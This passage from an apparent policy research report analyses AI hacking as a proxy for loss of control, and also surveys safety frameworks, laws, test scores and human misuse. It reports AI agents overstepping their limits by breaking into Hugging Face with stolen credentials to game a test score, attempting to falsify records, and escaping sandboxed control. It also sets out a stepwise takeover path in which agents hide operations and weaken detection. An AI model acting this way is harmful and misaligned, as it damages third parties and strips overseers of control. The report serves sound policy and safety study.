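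Without being told to, the agents in these incidents used criminals' methods, including stolen credentials, malicious uploads and fake identities. This supports the conceptual claim that attackers and uncontrolled agents draw on the same skills. However, none of the incidents was a full escape, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could survive on its own after breaking in. This limits what we can learn from them about AI hacking as a proxy for autonomous agent risk.

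The evidence is also limited because most of the known attacks happened during hacking tests, when a model was already looking for flaws and some of its safeguards were off. Those conditions probably made attacks on real targets more likely than they would be in ordinary use. The spreadsheet task is an important exception, because that agent tried to break into Artifactory even though its assignment had nothing to do with hacking.

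### Were the agents "rogue"?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* calls it the clearest such warning so far. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described it as the first cyber attack by autonomous agents, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences.

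The technology site Techdirt objected that "rogue" misdescribes software pursuing an assigned score. The objection is largely right about the agents' goals. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, and they didn't invent a new purpose or turn against OpenAI.

But OpenAI had also told them how they were allowed to pass it, and they knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside those limits. Pursuit of a score also doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chances to help others. OpenAI thinks they cooperated because they had been trained to work together on shared tasks. If so, the agents didn't need wills of their own to behave this way, but their behaviour still went beyond their instructions. "Rogue" is an accurate description in the sense that they acted outside their authority, though it would be misleading to imply that they rebelled.

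Other critics blame the companies. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an AI agent hacking tools and leave it running unwatched for days. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, also urges readers to be sceptical that the models went rogue. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the work continue, which supports the charge of poor supervision. But poor supervision only explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner, not why they attacked Hugging Face, so both the company's conduct and the model's propensity to attack need attention.

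OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make its models sound formidable. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, who thought the company's first statement was mainly public relations and only secondarily an admission of fault. This is a good reason to be careful with how OpenAI describes its models, but the main facts don't depend on its word alone. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, and METR read the agents' own messages.

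OpenAI temporarily lost control of the agents, though this judgment depends on which part of the definition matters most. The agents clearly acted against its wishes. Once staff investigated the alert of 19 July, they began stopping the tests within six hours, so OpenAI could still switch the agents off. But its attempt to correct the problem two weeks earlier had failed, and for the next eleven days it did not know that it needed to try again. It lost control more because of this ignorance than because the agents could resist shutdown.

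### How close was it to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in a personal essay published the same week as the report. Cotra wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", measured from a typical case of reward hacking six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass.

Cotra's 50 per cent was an estimate of how far AI behaviour had moved along a path towards takeover, not of the probability of takeover. The path begins inside an AI company, where agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and weaken the systems that might detect it. They then bring newer models into the operation as the company builds them. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents gradually gain control of its research, and eventually of the governments and armed forces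 that depend on its products. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, and thought it plausible that the rest could follow.

According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra predicted in July 2022 that models might seek rewards by exploiting security vulnerabilities instead of going through official channels. The July incident later matched that prediction in both method and motive.

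The "50%" estimate is harder to assess because nobody knows how long the path is. Cotra points to the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how willing they were to deceive. All of these increased greatly between the case of one agent editing a test and that of 700 agents attacking a company. But other requirements for a takeover had hardly changed. The agents had no known goal beyond the test, and they made little effort to hide from people.

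Cotra accepts that the agents were not trying hard to be stealthy, but thinks they easily could have been stealthy if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. Their attempts to falsify records make that plausible, but it is still a prediction about what the agents would have done in other circumstances, which was one of the questions METR's agreement with OpenAI left out.

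## Do safety frameworks and laws treat hacking as misuse, loss of control or both?

Most safety frameworks and laws treat hacking as misuse and put loss of control in a separate category. Two texts from 2025 partly combine them. OpenAI's April framework lists the ability to get past sandboxes and monitoring among the dangers of a model that is good at hacking. California's SB 53, passed five months later, covers cyberattacks that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Neither text gives this overlap as a reason for making cyber risk a higher priority, so they only partly support the historical claim that it was one.

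A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing severe risks from its AI models. Its main tool is usually the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company promises to take further precautions. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few governments have begun to make some of them law.

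Many thresholds refer to attacks "without human intervention". A criminal may want exactly this kind of attack, so such a threshold supports the historical claim only if it also covers systems that act against the wishes of their developer or user.

### OpenAI's separate categories in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described cybersecurity as covering risks from "use of the model for cyber-exploitation", which suggests a human user. It put replication under model autonomy. A model would reach Critical, the highest level of autonomy risk, if it could survive and copy itself "in the wild" with minimal instruction, get its own weights out despite the security of the time, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI explained that a model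 able to replicate or escape would be very difficult to control.

The categories overlapped a little even then. OpenAI introduced the model autonomy category by saying that people could misuse autonomous models to run large harmful operations that adapt and evade shutdown. When it explained why Critical hacking skill would be catastrophic, it mentioned attacks on its own infrastructure but didn't specify whether a person or the model would carry them out. It also acknowledged that the categories would probably interact.

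OpenAI was therefore aware of both dangers in 2023 but measured them separately. It would release a model only if the risk in each category was medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. A model that was poor at hacking but good at replicating could still have exceeded these limits.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI split the old model autonomy category, making self-improvement a tracked category and long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to research and removed persuasion from the framework.

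Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list from the start and kept its place. It became more prominent in 2025 partly because OpenAI removed other categories, leaving fewer on the list.

OpenAI also published its criteria for tracking a capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five, which the framework defines more fully:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
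- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not already cause the harm in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the process has begun.

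OpenAI wrote that self-improvement posed a distinct risk that was plausible, new and potentially impossible to remedy. It said the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet "sufficiently mature", though it thought both could qualify later. It did not say which of the five criteria replication had failed.

OpenAI may have chosen to track cybersecurity partly because hacking ability is easy to measure. In its announcement, OpenAI described the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Hacking exercises usually have a clear result, because an agent either retrieves the hidden string or doesn't. A developer could track hacking for this practical reason without deciding whether the greater danger comes from criminals or from the model.

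### Where loss of control entered OpenAI's cyber category

The same document contains the best evidence that the cybersecurity category took over part of the replication category's scope. OpenAI defined the replication category to cover a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources, and that causes severe harm by illegal means "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Because hacking is one of those capabilities, the definition excludes a model that uses hacking to cause the harm.

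Read literally, this puts a model that spreads by breaking into servers under cybersecurity, and one that spreads by renting servers with money from fraud under replication. Palisade's agents, which hacked their way onto new machines, would fall mostly under cybersecurity if they could do severe harm. The Fudan agents, which already had access to the hardware, would be closer to replication. OpenAI may have written the exclusion only to avoid counting the same harm twice, but it left replication by hacking in cybersecurity, a category with thresholds.

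OpenAI also added a loss-of-control risk to its description of High cyber capability, the lower of its two thresholds. It wrote that models able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring, and to pursue long tasks without direction, could undermine its ability to track and reduce every other risk. This risk would exist even if no outsider ever used the model.

For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI required security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. For High biological and chemical capability, it required only the first two, and for High self-improvement capability, only security controls. Hacking was therefore the only tracked capability for which the table of thresholds specifically required safeguards against misalignment at the High level.

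OpenAI added the requirement fifteen months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The risk it described is very close to what happened, since the agents got out of a sandbox and OpenAI lost track of them. But the requirement applied to large-scale internal deployment, and a test run might not have counted as deployment.

Two facts weaken this evidence. First, in its summary of the framework, OpenAI associated cybersecurity with large-scale attacks and self-improvement with "new challenges for human control of AI systems". Second, OpenAI listed a similar requirement under long-range autonomy, as a possible response for a model at the High level in any tracked category. OpenAI did link hacking to control, but presented the link as a secondary reason for concern.

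### High and Critical cyber capability

A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, a model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets when given only a goal. This is easier to meet than the 2023 wording, which required a model to find such flaws "across all software projects".

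The levels also differ in when OpenAI requires safeguards. A High model must have them before release, but a Critical model must have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for a Critical model.

This difference makes sense because holding back a release only stops customers from misusing the model. A thief could still steal the weights, an employee could abuse access to them, or the model could break out during training or testing. OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company as well as misalignment.

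At the Critical level, OpenAI treats hacking as both misuse and loss of control. But it treats Critical biological and self-improvement capabilities the same way, so this is not evidence that OpenAI thought hacking in particular combined the two risks. The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model.

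### Anthropic dropped both thresholds

Anthropic's framework changed in a different way. Under the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, a certain level of autonomous replication ability would have triggered ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, according to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026). Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were.

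In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but those safeguards would no longer be required automatically. Anthropic reasoned that replication ability, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". Anthropic was judging how dangerous replication is, whereas OpenAI later argued that the threat models needed more work.

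The same update added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic worried that progress might then outpace its ability to assess the risks. According to a note from May 2025, the danger Anthropic associated with such models involved AI systems carrying out "autonomous internal sabotage" and generally did not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, has no replication threshold or checkpoint. Of the four rows in its table of thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and one concerns automated research. The changelog has no specific explanation for the removal of replication. Anthropic explained the rewrite mainly by arguing that one careful developer cannot keep overall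 risk low if its competitors press ahead.

Neither version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework nor version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has a row for cyber operations. Earlier versions described "Cyber Operations" as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by finding zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic treated this as an area to investigate and did not attach fixed safeguards to it.

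In version 3.4, hacking matters mainly in two indirect ways. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights from theft, with stronger protection for more capable models. It also promises regular risk reports, which must cover the dangers in the table and can cover others. Laws may still require Anthropic to assess cyber risk, and it addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

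Anthropic had reason to consider hacking harmful, since by then it had caught spies using Claude and had developed Mythos. But the policy covers only the most extreme outcomes, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic handles other harms under separate rules. It may have judged that most AI-enabled hacking fell below that level, though it did not give this as its reason.

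Anthropic remained concerned about loss of control after it removed replication. By July 2026 it had renamed the sabotage row "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and have given access to sensitive assets, especially inside AI companies, where the systems could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. Such a system might not need to break in, because people would already have given it access. This is one of the possibilities that would weaken the conceptual claim about hacking.

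Anthropic acted on the same concern. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating research. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic gave the model's research ability as its reason for examining misalignment and did not mention hacking skill.

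### What other developers' thresholds have in common

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published on 13 February, compares members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January. Every member had identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic's rewritten framework took effect on 24 February without a cyber threshold.

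The Forum found that thresholds tend to describe either a model that greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treated the discovery of zero-days as an important sign of danger.

The first idea is plainly about misuse. The second could cover an uncontrolled agent, but the Forum explains it in terms of speed and scale. Automated attackers could work continuously against many targets at once and overwhelm defenders, which would be just as alarming if every agent obeyed its operator.

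The Forum does note that some frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from "unintentional hazards that emerge from a model's cyber capabilities". This is the closest it comes to the proxy view, because it recognises that hacking skill can cause harm nobody intended, but it doesn't develop the point. For threat modelling, it advises working out how people could deliberately misuse a model and which obstacles AI would remove for them. It recommends studying the Morris worm and NotPetya as examples of catastrophic attacks, but doesn't discuss Morris's inability to stop his own worm.

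The Forum's suggested indicators have the same emphasis. They include planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher levels of access inside a network, and attacking a well-defended target independently. An agent could do all of these on instruction, so none of them shows whether it would attack something else on its own initiative.

Company thresholds differ in how much help AI must give and to whom. Amazon refers to a "moderately skilled actor" who could use AI to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. The highest of Microsoft's four levels includes both low-skilled attackers and well-funded experts. Meta instead describes outcomes, including the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and large-scale fraud. The Forum observes that frameworks generally neglect what highly skilled attackers could do with AI, even though those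 attackers could cause the most harm.

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. It also had two cyber thresholds, one for a model that could help amateurs carry out severe attacks and one for a model that could attack poorly defended organisations on its own. The February 2025 version dropped the replication threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers.

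According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold by January 2026 covered "uplift", meaning help with high-impact attacks that would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company no longer had a separate threshold for autonomous attacks. Version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, deals elsewhere with misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Google DeepMind therefore separated misuse from loss of control more clearly over the same months in which OpenAI connected them.

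### Official texts from 2023 to 2026

The American executive order on AI of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its capabilities. One example was enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws. Another was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Under this definition, either capability could make a model dangerous, but the order did not connect the two. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

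The Bletchley Declaration followed two days later and came closer to connecting them, since it named cybersecurity as a special concern under both misuse and control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the declaration as covering misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity risks, as if these were separate. This small difference shows how easily the connection can be lost when later writers divide risks into categories.

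The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. The code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. It defines loss of control as people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication among the possible causes. OpenAI, by contrast, had moved self-replication to a research category three months earlier.

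California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the most important exception to this separation. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
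- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Whether the cyberattack clause covers an attack depends on how closely people supervised it. If a criminal released an agent and stopped watching it, the resulting attack would count even though it was misuse. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would also count if it did enough damage, and could fall under the clause on evading control too. But the 2025 spying campaign might not count, however much damage it did, because people chose the targets and approved important steps, and a court could find that this was meaningful oversight.

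Surprisingly, SB 53 covers expert help with biological weapons but not expert help with hacking, as long as a person properly supervises the attack. It therefore gives more weight to AI systems acting alone than any of the other texts do. A single clause covers both an AI system that an attacker launches and leaves unsupervised and one that attacks without anyone directing it to.

An earlier version of the clause appeared in SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. That bill covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which a model either conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The 2025 law kept attacks conducted by a model but dropped those in which it only gave instructions. California's definition of catastrophic cyber risk thus moved away from help for human attackers and towards attacks by AI systems, as expected if the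 historical claim is right.

But lawmakers may have had another reason to narrow the clause, since doing so would have made the law easier to pass. Helping someone find a software flaw looks much like ordinary security work, and developers would have objected to being held responsible for every customer who misused such help. The law's opening findings refer to catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions, and list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, without specifying which cause belongs with which example.

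New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. This could include hacking, though the wording didn't single it out. Developers would also have had to report certain incidents in which a model acted without a user's request or its weights escaped. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

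The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by their cause, with cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. It lists growing evidence of cyberattacks that use AI among the key developments since the previous edition, and attributes these attacks to malicious actors and groups associated with states. The report came out in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, which would be hard to file under either heading alone. Classifying risks by cause helps explain who or what went wrong, but it separates two risks that may depend on the same skill.

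### The same worry in two documents

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the California law and the European code. It has separate categories for cyber offence and loss of control, each with three tiers. The upper two cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels but include nothing about getting past sandboxes or monitoring. OpenAI put evasion of a developer's controls under loss of control instead.

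The loss-of-control tiers still describe skills that hackers use. Examples for the middle tier include inserting hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review, and finding and exploiting gaps in monitoring systems. A top-tier model can acquire resources despite active attempts to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

OpenAI also split California's clause on unsupervised conduct. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, but not cyberattacks, which the law lists beside them. OpenAI put those in its cyber category, which follows the European wording about malicious actors. As a result, the same company put a model's ability to defeat its own safeguards under hacking in one document and under loss of control in another. The choice of heading depends partly on which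 law or internal process a document has to serve, so it is weak evidence of what the writers feared most.

| Text | Date | Hacking | Loss of control or replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | October 2023 | Automated discovery and use of flaws | Separate example: evading human control |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | A special concern after both misuse and control | Not separated from hacking |
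| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | Own category, centred on use by people | Separate category, includes replication |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Own category, includes bypassing sandboxes | Replication moved to research |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Help for malicious actors | Separate risk, includes replication |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Attacks without meaningful oversight | Separate clause: evading control |
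| Google DeepMind, version 3 | September 2025 | Help with high-impact attacks | Separate approach to misalignment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | No threshold | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |

### Did cyber take over from replication?

Developers may have stopped tracking replication because cyber thresholds now covered the same risk. OpenAI's framework provides some support for this explanation. In a single revision, OpenAI removed the replication threshold, left replication by hacking to the cyber category, and required protection against misaligned models with High hacking skill.

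The idea that cyber thresholds replaced replication thresholds doesn't fit the other two developers. Anthropic removed its cyber category along with replication, so cyber can't have been the replacement. Google DeepMind removed its replication threshold and later its threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of six companies, none of the cyber thresholds mentions a model copying itself, gathering resources or resisting shutdown, as some should if they had generally taken over from replication.

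AI research is the more obvious replacement for replication. Anthropic added a threshold for it in the same update that reduced replication to a checkpoint, and OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category when it moved replication to a research category. Both companies say they are concerned that AI progress could become too fast to oversee, and Anthropic also came to worry about sabotage from inside the company. The concern is still loss of control, but the scenario is now a model that stays and helps build its successors rather than one that escapes.

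Alternatively, developers may have dropped replication for the reasons they gave, while keeping cyber as a misuse category. Anthropic's reason is plausible. Leike and METR had both described agents that might spread and be hard to remove without necessarily causing a catastrophe, so replication alone may not justify the strictest precautions. But Anthropic's argument applied only to the levels of ability it had first considered, and the company did not replace them with a higher threshold.

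OpenAI's reason is less convincing. It had defined a Critical level for replication in 2023, and the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the relevant skills, in the same month that OpenAI called the threat models immature. Even good tests don't establish how replication would lead to severe harm, which a threat model has to explain. But the immaturity of the threat models was a reason to do more work, and the later replication experiments made that work more urgent.

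A less flattering explanation is that developers removed the replication thresholds because their models were about to cross them. The timing fits, since replication results improved quickly after 2024 and crossing a threshold would have required costly safeguards. However, both companies kept their thresholds for biological weapons, and later applied or prepared stricter safeguards as their models approached those thresholds. There is no direct evidence that they dropped the replication thresholds to avoid this cost.

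On balance, the second reading fits better, because replication seems to have lost its place for separate reasons. However, OpenAI did not continue to treat cyber purely as a misuse category. In April 2025 it connected hacking to its own ability to control models, and later that year California's lawmakers moved towards addressing unsupervised attacks. These two developments are the strongest documentary evidence for the historical claim, because both came well before July 2026.

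The connection became more explicit after the Hugging Face intrusion. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the intrusion and the finding about Astra as signs of growing risk, though it introduced the finding with the word "separately". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had a single heading for protecting released models against both misuse and misalignment. These documents show how one company reacted to its own accident, but they cannot explain why cyber risk had become prominent before it.

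Company frameworks up to July 2026 do not show cyber risk gaining priority relative to biological risk, as it should have if the historical claim were right. OpenAI tracked both throughout, while Anthropic kept two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and had none for hacking. California's law is again an exception, but only a partial one. It treats biological weapons as a problem of AI giving people expert help and cyberattacks as a problem of AI systems acting alone, but it gives neither priority.

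## Can human misuse alone explain why cyber risk rose?

Human misuse explains most of the rise in concern about AI hacking before July 2026. In the eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main announcements about AI hacking all cited human attackers as the reason for concern. Misuse explains less of what followed the intrusion. It also doesn't fully account for two earlier texts, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and California's SB 53, which gave some weight to AI systems acting on their own.

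### Attackers were already using AI

The spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did most of the work, but people decided when to go from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to get further in, and which data to take.

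The human operators' decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. Even at ten minutes of human time per hour of Claude's work, one operator could run about six break-ins at once.

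The attackers relied mostly on free security tools, so other groups could copy the method. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so its account can't show how common such attacks were.

A year later, attackers were moving from prompting AI models to deploying teams of agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google's main example was a system it named exploit_agent, which its investigators found on a server the attackers had left exposed. When a software maker publishes a security fix, exploit_agent compares the code before and after, works out which flaw the fix repairs, then writes and runs an exploit. It can therefore attack organisations that have not yet installed the fix.

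The server also held data stolen from victims, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state. In September, Google had reported finding no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

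The evidence that the attacks were "fully automated" is strongest for the steps from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Investigators also found scripts for later stages, such as guessing passwords and exploring a network, but the scripts don't establish that agents ran those stages alone. The attacks were still misuse, because a person built the system, connected it to AI models and set it running.

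Other attackers were using ready-made tools. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and other hackers had been using ARTEX, an AI tool for testing security, against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies since at least August. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, says that such tools can exploit simple flaws and change tactics when something fails, but "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

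Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That total includes attacks made without AI, so it can't be used to measure how much AI contributed. A lot of AI-written attack code also doesn't work. After the maintainers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most failed.

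The November findings are good evidence that misuse is a serious problem, but they came too late to explain why concern rose in 2025 and early 2026. Google's discovery in May 2026 fits the dates better. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this.

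### Test scores jumped in 2025

Models' measured hacking skill improved sharply just before the warnings about it became more urgent. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, tracks scores on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Most models scored below 25 per cent in late 2024, and the largest gains came in the second half of 2025.

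Public exercises can exaggerate progress, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Irregular therefore also uses private tasks, the hardest of which require a model to combine several flaws or decipher an undocumented system. Scores on those tasks rose at about the same time. OpenAI reported a similar jump on its own capture-the-flag test, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes steady gains on tasks suited to an apprentice.

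| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10%, early 2024 | 82%, November 2025 |
| AISI's apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10%, early 2024 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Irregular's hardest private tasks | Near zero, mid-2025 | About 60%, late 2025 |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag test | 27%, August 2025 | 76%, November 2025 |

The OpenAI figures compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version specialised for coding, so some of the gain may come from that specialisation. But scores improved on four different tests, and because Irregular's tasks are private, memorised answers are unlikely to account for all of the gain.

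AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

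Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results began a new trend or were a one-off jump. The test had become too easy to distinguish the two, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI has harder tests, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack on a small simulated company network. A later version of Mythos Preview finished one range, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts. It finished the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. In both ranges the model started with some access to the network and faced no defenders, so AISI doesn't take these results to predict success against well-protected organisations.

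The timing of these gains fits the rival explanation well. In December 2025, a month after the 76 per cent score, OpenAI announced that it would prepare for each new model as though it could reach High cyber capability. But better hacking skill also makes an uncontrolled agent more dangerous, so we can't tell from the scores alone which danger OpenAI had in mind.

### Cheap to test, with agencies ready to respond

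Hacking is unusually easy to score. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 past flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, automatically checks for 16 separate abilities. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, neither a person nor an AI model has to judge the results. A developer who can score a skill automatically can also train a model on it by rewarding the attempts that score well.

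Automatic scoring has limits. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents later tried to cheat on, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The designers had added an AI judge to check which flaw a model used. Even so, a laboratory can run thousands of these attempts in a few days, whereas testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is slow, and nobody can safely test the weapon itself.

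Developers may not need to train models for hacking to make them better at it. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If hacking skill comes with better coding, then every company competing to sell coding assistants is also making its models better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to. Using these skills is also cheap. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a thousand runs searching one operating system for flaws cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen.

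Governments also had people whose job was to deal with hacking. The FBI could send its ARTEX warning through an existing alert system. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which already advises businesses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had held a contest for automated hacking systems about ten years before Mythos Preview. Software makers and researchers already had rules for reporting flaws privately and giving developers time to fix them.

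An official worried about AI-assisted attacks could give the problem to an existing agency with staff and a budget, while an official worried about an escaped AI agent would first have to work out whose job it was. This difference could make cyber risk more prominent even if the two dangers were equally serious. It is the least well documented part of the rival explanation, though, because the evidence shows that governments could respond quickly, not that they prioritized cyber risk for that reason.

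### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. When a user asked it to, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

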